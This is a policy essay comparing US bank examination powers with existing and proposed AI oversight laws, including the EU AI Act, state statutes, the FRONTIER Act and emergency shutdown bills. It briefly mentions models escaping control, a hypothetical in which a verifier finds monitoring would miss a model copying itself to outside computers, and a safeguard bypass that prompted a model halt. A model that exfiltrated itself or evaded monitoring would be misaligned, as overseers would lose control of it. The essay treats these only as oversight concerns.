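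Lying to examiners can be a crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Obstructing examination of financial institution* (2023), anyone who "corruptly obstructs" a federal examination of a bank faces up to five years in prison. K&L Gates' *Obstructing Bank Examinations Is a Costly Crime* (2018) describes an American bank that limited how many suspicious transactions its staff reviewed for money laundering and hid the limit from the OCC. The bank paid more than $610 million to settle the resulting case. Within a month, the US subsidiary of a Dutch bank pleaded guilty to obstructing an examination.

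### From a private finding to an enforcement order

The OCC had the power to examine banks long before it had a sensible way to act on what it found. Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that its main sanction in the nineteenth century was closing the bank, which it could do only if the bank had broken the law. Closing a bank could deprive a town of credit, so examiners mostly relied on persuasion and an implied threat. The FDIC began with a similarly blunt power to end a bank's deposit insurance. Congress authorized cease-and-desist orders and the removal of managers in 1966, and fines in 1978.

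Today examiners first respond to most problems with a supervisory finding, which in the United States is usually a "matter requiring attention". They issue these notices routinely, and a notice has no immediate consequences. If the bank does not fix the weakness, the agency can escalate. It can also lower the bank's rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers subjects such as capital, management and liquidity. A low rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and can require it to get approval before changing directors or senior managers. An agency can also hold up a merger, and Tarullo says banks may address their supervisors' concerns considerably more diligently when they want one approved.

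The formal powers are in section 1818 of Title 12. The Federal Reserve reproduces it under the heading *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*, which dates from when ending insurance was the only remedy. The table lists the main steps, though an agency may skip some in a serious case.

| Step | What the agency does | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory finding | Tells the bank privately to correct a weakness | An examiner's judgement |
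| Informal agreement | Gets written commitments from the bank's board | The board's consent |
| Cease-and-desist order | Orders the bank to stop a practice and repair the damage | An unsafe or unsound practice, or a breach of law or of a written condition |
| Removal | Bars a manager or director from banking | Misconduct that caused harm or personal gain, together with dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety |
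| Fines | Charges the bank or an individual for each day of a violation | Rising levels of fault for rising amounts |
| End of deposit insurance | Withdraws federal insurance after notice and a hearing | Unsafe practices, an unsafe condition or a breach of law |

An agency can issue a cease-and-desist order before any harm occurs. Under the U.S. Code, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a bank is about to engage in an unsafe practice. A bank that contests the order gets a hearing inside the agency and can then appeal to a federal court. In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order that binds the bank immediately, and the bank has ten days to ask a judge to lift it. Most banks consent to orders rather than contest them publicly.

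This history shows that an AI supervisor would need more than the power to revoke a licence. If revocation were its only sanction, officials would hesitate to shut down a company with hundreds of millions of users over a badly run safety test, and the company would know that.

### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

In September 2016 the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the city of Los Angeles fined Wells Fargo $185 million. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. A year later the bank raised its estimate to 3.5 million.

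On 2 February 2018 the Fed, which supervises the bank's parent company, issued a cease-and-desist order with Wells Fargo's consent. The order barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the Fed was satisfied. Wells Fargo's board had to submit plans to improve its own oversight and the company's risk management, and then pay for an independent review of how it had carried them out. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors that year.

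The Fed's limit on Wells Fargo's growth let the bank keep taking deposits and making loans, but to expand one business it had to shrink another. The Fed did not need to put a value on the harm to customers, because a profitable bank that cannot grow loses more each year its rivals expand. JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion while the limit was in force. The Fed made only small adjustments, such as letting Wells Fargo make additional emergency loans to small businesses in April 2020, during the pandemic. It lifted the limit in June 2025, after more than seven years.

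Individuals faced penalties too. The OCC banned the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking in 2020, and he paid $17.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing an examination. In 2015 she had helped prepare a memo for the OCC that left out how many employees had lost their jobs over sales misconduct and how few suspicious cases the bank had investigated. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

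The case shows how much a supervisor can do without an instrument of its own. The Fed limited Wells Fargo's total assets without touching its accounts, and it could easily check compliance because banks report their total assets every quarter and examiners can inspect the underlying records. An AI supervisor might impose a similar limit on a developer that repeatedly hid failed safety tests, for example by freezing the amount of compute it could use for training until its controls improved. The limit would depend on accurate compute records, and it would constrain the developer less as training became more efficient.

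Misconduct at Wells Fargo went on for more than a decade while the OCC had examiners inside the bank. Their right to see everything did not ensure that they looked in the right place or acted promptly when they did.

### Why banks talk to their examiners

Tolstedt's memo shows that a bank can mislead its examiners, but supervision usually relies on banks to volunteer bad news. Two protections make disclosure less risky for banks.

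Examination reports, ratings and supervisory findings are "confidential supervisory information". They belong to the agency, so the bank may not publish them, even to reassure its investors. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents, exempts them. A bank can therefore admit to examiners that its model for estimating losses is wrong without setting off a run by depositors or a fall in its share price.

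The second protection covers privileged legal documents. A company's conversations with its lawyers about legal advice are normally privileged, so an opponent in court cannot demand them. But a company that shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the privilege, and most American courts have applied this rule even when the outsider was a government agency. In 2006 Congress made an exception for banks in section 1828(x) of Title 12. A bank that gives a privileged document to its supervisor in the course of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else.

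An AI developer has no such protection. Suppose its lawyers write a memo on whether the company would be liable if criminals got past a model's safeguards. If the developer voluntarily gave the memo to an evaluator, people who later sued might obtain it. A careful general counsel would tell staff to share as little as possible, so the developer might withhold its frankest analysis from the people best placed to use it.

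Neither protection stops the agency from using what it learns against the bank or referring crimes to prosecutors. A drawback of secrecy is that the public usually learns what examiners knew only after a bank has failed. Tarullo points out that a bank always knows when its supervisor has been too harsh and can complain to the agency's leaders or a friendly member of Congress, while outsiders rarely find out that a supervisor was too lenient. He doubts that publishing more would solve this, partly because supervisors might switch to informal conversations that leave no record.

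Secrecy would be harder to justify for AI than for banks. Publishing a bank's weakness can cause the failure that examiners are trying to prevent, because depositors may run. If a supervisor disclosed that a model can help attack power grids, the model would be no more capable of doing so, and grid operators would have time to prepare. Details of how to get past the model's safeguards should still stay secret.

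### Warrants, consent and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches, so an ordinary company can often turn away an inspector who comes without a warrant. In 1975 a federal safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, learned that nobody had complained about him and refused to let the inspector into the part of the shop that was closed to the public. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant. The government could get one by showing that it had picked the business under a neutral inspection plan, without showing that Barlow had probably broken the law.

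Banks are in a weaker position to resist examination because it is a condition of their charters, deposit insurance and access to Fed loans. A bank that objects can leave banking, but it has little to gain by fighting, since refusing would put its charter at risk.

The Supreme Court also allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Court upheld a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the law must limit their time, place and scope clearly enough to substitute for a warrant.

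This exception is narrow. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Court struck down a city ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners who refused could be jailed without first having a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker whether the demand was proper. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. The list included neither hotels nor banks, though the case was not about banks.

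A frontier developer could argue that it resembles a hotel, because governments have barely regulated it and it sells an ordinary commercial service. The government could answer with Donovan v. Dewey (1981), a case about mines, in which the Court observed that a long history of regulation could not be the only test, since a new industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. The Patel majority also gave weight to the fact that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, which a frontier developer would find hard to claim about its own business after the summer of 2026.

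The Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them or lets rivals use them. The case concerned data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell a product. Monsanto had a claim over data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not over data it submitted later, because companies could by then read in the law how the agency might use it.

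Congress should therefore set rules for how examiners may use what they learn before AI developers hand anything over. An examiner who reads about a training method and keeps it confidential takes little from its owner, but one who recommends the method to another company may be giving away property, even if both companies become safer.

A licence might not settle the matter either, even if the government argued that developers accept examination in exchange for permission to train large models. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), a dispute over raisins, the Court said that selling produce across state lines was not a special government benefit that officials could use to make a farmer give up property without payment. A developer would make the same argument about selling software. Congress could strengthen its position by offering something real in return, such as protection from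 some lawsuits, or by writing a law that would survive even if courts rejected the consent argument.

### Six clauses for an AI examination law

A law that took the second route would need a clear definition of the companies it covered, limits on what examiners may ask for, and a quick way to challenge them. As an illustration, and leaving aside how the licence itself would work, the examination clauses could read like this in plain words:

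1. Model access. Examiners may test any frontier model that a licensed developer has trained, whether or not it has released the model, at any reasonable hour and without suspecting an offence. The developer must provide versions with and without safeguards, and the computers to run them. Examiners may not take away a copy of the weights.
2. Logs. The developer must keep records of its training runs, safety tests, security breaches and internal use of its models for three years. It must show examiners any of these records that they request, and from the moment of the request nobody may alter or delete them.
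3. Staff interviews. Examiners may question any director, employee or contractor, under oath if they choose. No contract may forbid a person to answer, and the developer may not punish anyone for answering truthfully.
4. Compute records. Affiliates of the developer, and companies that rent computing capacity to it, must show examiners how much it has used, when and on which machines.
5. Confidentiality. Examiners may use what they learn only for supervision, and must warn officials and threatened businesses of serious dangers without revealing trade secrets. A developer that hands over a privileged document keeps the privilege against everyone else.
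6. Refusals and orders. A developer that objects to a demand may ask a judge to rule within five days, and must preserve the evidence in the meantime. If it still refuses after losing, it faces daily fines and then loss of its licence. Anyone who corruptly misleads an examiner commits a crime. The agency may order a developer to stop an unsafe practice, or one that it is about to begin, and in an emergency the order takes effect at once.

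Most of this has a direct model in banking law. The clause on compute records resembles the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets supervisors examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank had done it on its own premises. The five-day review meets the requirement in Patel and would hinder examiners little, because nobody may delete the logs in the meantime.

AI supervision would differ most from bank supervision in its need for access to the models themselves. A bank examiner can learn most of what matters about a loan from the file, but accurate documents about a model may still leave out what it can do. Examiners would have to run the model themselves, and the developer would have to set aside expensive chips for them. A company short of compute would have a reason to dispute how much the examiners needed, so the law might have to set a minimum.

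A new AI agency might have to go to court to impose fines. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks to fine them for fraud. It is not yet clear how far the ruling extends to other agencies, but an AI agency that imposed its own fines would invite a legal challenge.

The weakest term in the six clauses is "unsafe practice". Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound" for banks, and supervisors gave the phrase meaning over decades of cases by comparing a bank's conduct with that of prudent banks. AI has no such history, so the agency's first leaders would largely decide what the law required, and their successors could decide differently, as has recently happened in banking.

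### How US agencies narrowed supervision in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define an "unsafe or unsound practice" for the first time. The definition would generally cover an imprudent practice only if continuing it would be likely to cause the bank material financial harm. Tarullo, writing after June 2026, still describes this as a proposal. The Fed did not join the proposal, but Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the Fed had aligned its supervision with the same standard. She wanted examiners to pay less attention to "processes" and "documentation".

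The Fed also changed its rating system in November 2025 so that a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if examiners rate its governance and controls "deficient". In April 2026 the heads of its supervision staff issued a memo requiring specific approval for any horizontal review, in which examiners look at the same issue at several banks. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2025 that the Fed would cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent.

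Banks had asked for much of this. They complained that examiners issued supervisory findings over trivial matters, insisted on one "best practice" when a bank's own method worked just as well, and in effect imposed rules without the public comment the law requires for new regulations. Their supporters can also cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after its examiners had focused on how it managed its liquidity and largely missed how dangerous its actual position had become.

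Tarullo, a Fed governor from 2009 to 2017, took a leading part in writing the rules that followed the financial crisis. He has a record to defend, but he accepts part of the banks' case. When agency leaders give examiners a list of priorities, he explains, examiners tend to treat it as a checklist and may issue findings over small problems to show their superiors they are doing their job. He also agrees that horizontal reviews should not force every bank to adopt the same procedures. Woods, the former British supervisor, draws a similar limit. He compares supervisors to doctors, and a patient would rightly be suspicious of a doctor who recommended a brand of car.

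But Tarullo calls the focus on material financial risk "badly misguided". His main objection is that regulators cannot measure the risk that a bank will fail, so they regulate what they can measure, such as capital, and banks adjust to the measure. Under an early international rule, a bank needed capital to back a promise to lend only if the promise lasted more than a year, so banks soon offered many credit lines that lasted just under a year. Examiners inside the banks could see the risk building up, although nobody had broken a rule.

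The case of Silicon Valley Bank supports his argument at least as strongly as it supports the banks'. Its official capital was well above the minimum, and it reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022. Had it valued its bonds at market prices, its equity would have been about minus $3 billion. An examiner who trusted the required ratios would have thought the bank was sound. The banks are right that its examiners looked at the wrong things, but the ratios on which the new Fed ratings depend would not have corrected that mistake.

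Tarullo also objects to how the agencies made the changes, a process he calls "stealth deregulation". Weakening a capital rule requires a public proposal and a comment period, but agency leaders can weaken supervision by instructing staff or by asking for more proof before they approve an enforcement order. Outsiders may not learn what has changed until a bank fails.

A material financial risk test would make even less sense for AI. Financial harm to the developer is a poor measure of danger, since a model that helps criminals may be very profitable. AI also has no equivalent of a capital ratio, so an AI examiner would spend most of the time checking whether the company's tests are sound, who reviewed them and what happened when they failed. Bowman wants bank examiners to play down these matters.

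The retreat has not changed the statutes so far. The agencies can cut horizontal reviews by memo, but they cannot cancel the annual examination, which Congress requires by law. After hundreds of savings institutions failed in the 1980s, Congress also required supervisors to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls through set categories, which gives lenient officials less room to delay. An AI law could likewise fix how often examiners visit and require them to test every new frontier model. It could not yet set the point at which they must act, because developers and officials have not agreed on a measure of danger.

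## What AI overseers can compel today and under pending bills

No government can yet examine a frontier developer in the way the OCC examines a bank. The European Union comes closest, under a law already in force. Three American states require developers to report certain facts, and members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers. The federal government has no AI safety statute, so when it wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, it used a law written for another purpose.

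### The export-control order of June 2026

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The department's June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could cover foreign nationals inside the United States because export law has long covered "deemed exports". If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, for example, the law treats it as an export to the colleague's home country.

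That idea fits a chip design or source code better than a chatbot. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives neither its weights nor its code. Commerce had long advised companies that letting customers use software on the provider's own computers is not by itself an export. The closest thing to a rule on models, a January 2025 regulation, would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Anthropic therefore had a serious argument that the letter went beyond the law.

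Anthropic had good reasons not to test the argument in court. Congress exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a court might have considered little more than whether Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic complied, and Commerce lifted the last limits on 30 June.

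The order got two models off the market quickly, but its terms had little to do with the alleged danger, which was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An American criminal could use the technique as easily as a foreign one, but export law gave Commerce no control over American customers, who lost access only as a side effect. The law also did not entitle Commerce to run the models. Export investigators can demand records, but the department's two weeks of analysis relied on Anthropic's cooperation.

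The law also did not require Commerce to publish its evidence, set an end date or hold a hearing. LawAI, a think tank, argued about a week later that the government should handle such risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". The problem seems to have continued after June. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the administration as regularly blocking frontier releases on unspecified criteria. ARI wants a new law and so has reason to stress the point, but people in Silicon Valley were making the same complaint that summer.

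### The European AI Act

The European Commission has the strongest powers in force. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information that month. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

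Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. It must state its legal basis and purpose but doesn't need evidence of a breach, so this power resembles a bank examiner's right to see a bank's files.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test a model if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The developer must provide access through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Unlike bank examiners, who visit on a schedule, the AI Office needs one of these grounds to test a model.

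Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request, withholds access to its model or gives misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after a test has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

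None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's offices or question its staff about a model. When a developer builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, Article 75 gives the Commission the powers of a product safety inspector, including unannounced visits. But those visits concern the rules for the product, such as the requirement that a chatbot tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act is also weakest before release, because a developer that kept a model for its own staff could argue that it had never put the model on the European market.

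### State laws and voluntary testing

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

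New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The department knows how to examine companies, but under the new law it will mostly receive reports.

Illinois adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. These audits check whether a company has kept its own promises, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

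No official in these states has a clear right to run a model or order its withdrawal. California may go further. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November call for the state to set baseline standards and would allow emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but that it is hard to know what evidence should trigger it and whether anyone has tried the procedure.

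The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test frontier models themselves, often before release, and know far more about them than any state regulator. But they have no legal right to test them. CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under such agreements, a developer can limit the testing time, the version of the model and what the testers may publish. It can also refuse to renew.

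In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have established CAISI by law but had it write voluntary guidelines, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July leaves CAISI out.

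### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill Hughes criticised for letting companies hire their own evaluators, sets requirements by developer size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed verifier to assess it continuously.

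Under the revenue tests, a laboratory that had raised and spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would need neither a verifier nor a framework, however capable its models were. Such a company might also be the hardest for outsiders to judge, since it would have few customers to notice a problem.

Verifiers would have much of the access a bank examiner has. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes access to unredacted "materials, records, and assessments at any time". The bill itself also covers personnel and systems, so a verifier could interview staff and test models, but it limits access to what is "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. At least every six months, verifiers would report simultaneously to the company and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so the company could not soften a report before officials saw it.

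Officials would oversee the model indirectly. The under secretary could read the verifier's unredacted files and order an extra assessment after an incident, but could not send government staff to run the model. The rules on documents are uneven. One clause gives officials only a redacted copy of the annual audit, while another requires the developer to send them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

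The larger weakness is that the bill has no clear penalty for a poor reply to a bad report. Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's monitoring would miss a model trying to copy itself to outside computers, and recommends a correction. The developer has 14 days to describe the action it has taken or "intends to take", and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill fines a company up to $1 million a day for failing to reply. If the reply is inadequate, the attorney general could go to court if the company had broken its own framework or the minimum federal rules for frameworks, and later regulations might require some corrections. Otherwise the developer could accept an unfavourable opinion and carry on. A bank that responded this way to a supervisory finding would risk a cease-and-desist order.

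The standard would also be hard to apply. A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so a private firm would be deciding how much danger the public should accept. A verifier that judged wrongly could lose its licence, but victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. In its plan, ARI opposes such immunity for any verifier whose work the public really relies on.

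The duty to hire a verifier would not begin until a year after the government had licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. ARI points out that no healthy market in verifiers exists yet. If no suitable verifier applied for a license, the duty would never begin.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary who would carry it out. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. The bill provides no general budget, and it allows fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

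### Who could halt a model, and for how long

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary the power the department lacked in June. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the developer break it, which would probably include a cloud company still serving the model. It would cover altered copies of the model and new models trained largely on the original's outputs. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and an individual who wilfully violated it could spend ten years in prison.

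The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could then request a hearing before an official the secretary had chosen, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the secretary made it final. A shutdown as long as the 18 days Anthropic's models were offline in June could therefore begin and end without a judge reviewing the evidence.

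A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding. The developer could challenge it in the federal court in Washington, which could overturn it only if it were arbitrary or unlawful.

Other proposals would give the government less time to act alone. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would make Commerce persuade a federal judge before halting anything and would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic lost two products to a letter in June, so its preference for a judge is not surprising, and it is not unreasonable as long as a judge can act on the same day.

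On 30 November Amodei outlined principles that seem to go further than the draft. They include government authority to block models that fail independent tests and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered that attack. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside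 structured testing, while the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrain the government. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block any other attempt. This provision looks like a response to the June letter, but it might not have prevented the letter. Commerce could say it was acting to keep technology from foreign rivals rather than to prevent an imminent catastrophe, and the developer would have to prove that this reason was a pretext.

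### Floors, examiners and charters

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", Trahan's original summary names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November she published a revised summary that would let stronger state laws stand and override only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The revised approach would also require someone to decide which laws are stronger. California's 15-day incident-reporting deadline is weaker than a federal 72-hour one, but it is harder to rank an annual audit by a private firm against a state's power to set standards.

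On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, while leaving states free to do more. The three representatives are still asking for comments and have not introduced a bill.

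ARI's plan is much closer to bank supervision. Government teams would test models, while a standing team based on the Fed's supervision of the largest banks would examine each developer's safety practices. ARI wants both because each can expose a failure that the other misses. A test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, and an examination can show that the company never ran the test.

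It would also leave the government to decide in every case whether a company's framework is good enough, though private verifiers might eventually help check whether the company follows it. If a developer and its examiners disagreed about a safeguard, work would stop until they settled the disagreement. Verifiers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its income from one developer. Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their research AI systems are doing, since that could make any fixed standard out of date. The agency might adopt a national laboratory's special hiring rules to pay its experts. The regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

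Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed bank-style charters for AI companies. Under the framework she released on 1 October, an AI company would need a public charter to operate and would have to get it reapproved every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Executives would have to certify their company's safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and companies would have to build emergency shutdown controls that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order. The framework is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

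The comparison with national banks is loose, because a bank gets its charter from the OCC and keeps it indefinitely, while Jayapal would have Congress itself approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A closer precedent is the Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered for 20 years in 1791 and allowed to lapse in 1811. Congress chartered a second one in 1816, and President Jackson vetoed its renewal. An AI company that depended on a vote in Congress might put as much effort into lobbying as into safety. The framework would also forbid a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. That rule would presumably break up Google, and it has little to do with examination.

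None of these proposals is likely to become law quickly. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies opportunities for bipartisan bills on frontier safety but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

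### The closest powers to examination

The table shows who would hold each power.

| Measure | Demand information | Test the model | Enter or interview | Order a correction or halt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Commission | Commission or its appointed experts | Nobody, for models | Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, New York and Illinois laws (enacted) | States receive set reports | No official | Private auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | No clear power | Up to $1 million a violation in California, $3 million for repeats in New York |
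| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (voluntary) | Nobody | Both, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| US export controls (in force, but doubtful for model use) | Commerce, for records | Nobody | Investigators, for suspected offences | Commerce, by requiring a licence | Fines and up to 20 years in prison |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Commerce | Licensed verifier | Licensed verifier | Commerce, for emergencies | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million and prison for defying an emergency order |
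| ARI's plan (proposal) | Federal regulator | Government examiners | Government examiners | Federal regulator | Amounts left to Congress |
| Jayapal's charter (framework) | New charter authority | Officials and certified nonprofits | Federal inspectors, with rights still undefined | Federal inspectors | Civil penalties, and perjury charges for executives |

Among the laws in force, Article 92 of the AI Act comes closest to examination, because it lets public officials test a model without its developer's consent. The FRONTIER Act would allow a deeper review of the company, including its staff and internal models, but a private firm chosen by the developer would conduct it. ARI's plan is the only detailed proposal here that would put public examiners permanently in charge of both testing models and reviewing companies. The fines also differ in size. A developer fined $1 million a day would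 take more than four years to owe the $1.5 billion that the Commission could in principle impose at once on a company with $50 billion in turnover.

The AI Act, the state laws and the FRONTIER Act all lack some ordinary features of bank examination. None lets public officials routinely question a frontier developer's staff under oath, or lets a developer share privileged documents with an examiner without losing the privilege. They also don't give officials a right to get computing records from the cloud companies that rent machines to developers, although those records could show whether a developer had started a large undisclosed training run.

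The lack of inspection powers matters most after a suspension. If the commerce secretary suspended a model under the FRONTIER Act, government inspectors would have no right to enter the company and check that staff had stopped using it. The under secretary could order an extra assessment from a verifier, but only at the largest developers. At any other company, officials would have to rely on the company's own account or wait for a whistleblower.

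## Whether an overseer that depends on the firm can know enough

Even an inspector with all the legal powers of a bank examiner would see a company mostly through the company's own records. A bank examiner chooses the questions, but the bank's staff classify the loans, build the models that estimate losses and write the board papers. Similarly, a frontier developer designs most of its own safety tests, runs them and stores the logs. An examiner would especially want to know about the conduct of AI agents, some of which the company itself may not have noticed.

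Supervisors can tolerate some of this dependence. Tarullo cites economists who distinguish what an official could prove to others from what an official can only observe. A minimum capital ratio needs proof because a bank may contest it in court, but supervision can also use observation. An examiner who sees that traders ignore the risk manager in meetings can press the bank to change, even though no number would prove the problem. People who want examiners inside AI companies think such observation would reveal enough, but many who want the government to hold weights or compute doubt it.

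### What studies of bank supervision have found

Most of the evidence comes from banking. The United States has thousands of banks, and supervisors have sometimes treated similar banks differently for reasons that had little to do with the banks themselves.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used one such difference in a 2020 article in the Journal of Finance. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors in each spend extra time on its largest banks. A medium-sized bank therefore gets more attention in a district of small banks than it would in a district of larger ones. They used records of how examiners spent their hours, and compared banks near the top of their district with similar banks that ranked lower elsewhere. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans and more stable results, and suffered less when the industry did badly, but they did not grow more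 slowly or earn less.

It is less clear why the extra attention helped. Examiners may have found problems that managers had missed, or managers may have taken fewer risks because someone was watching. The second effect would not require examiners to know much, but it works only on people who worry about getting caught.

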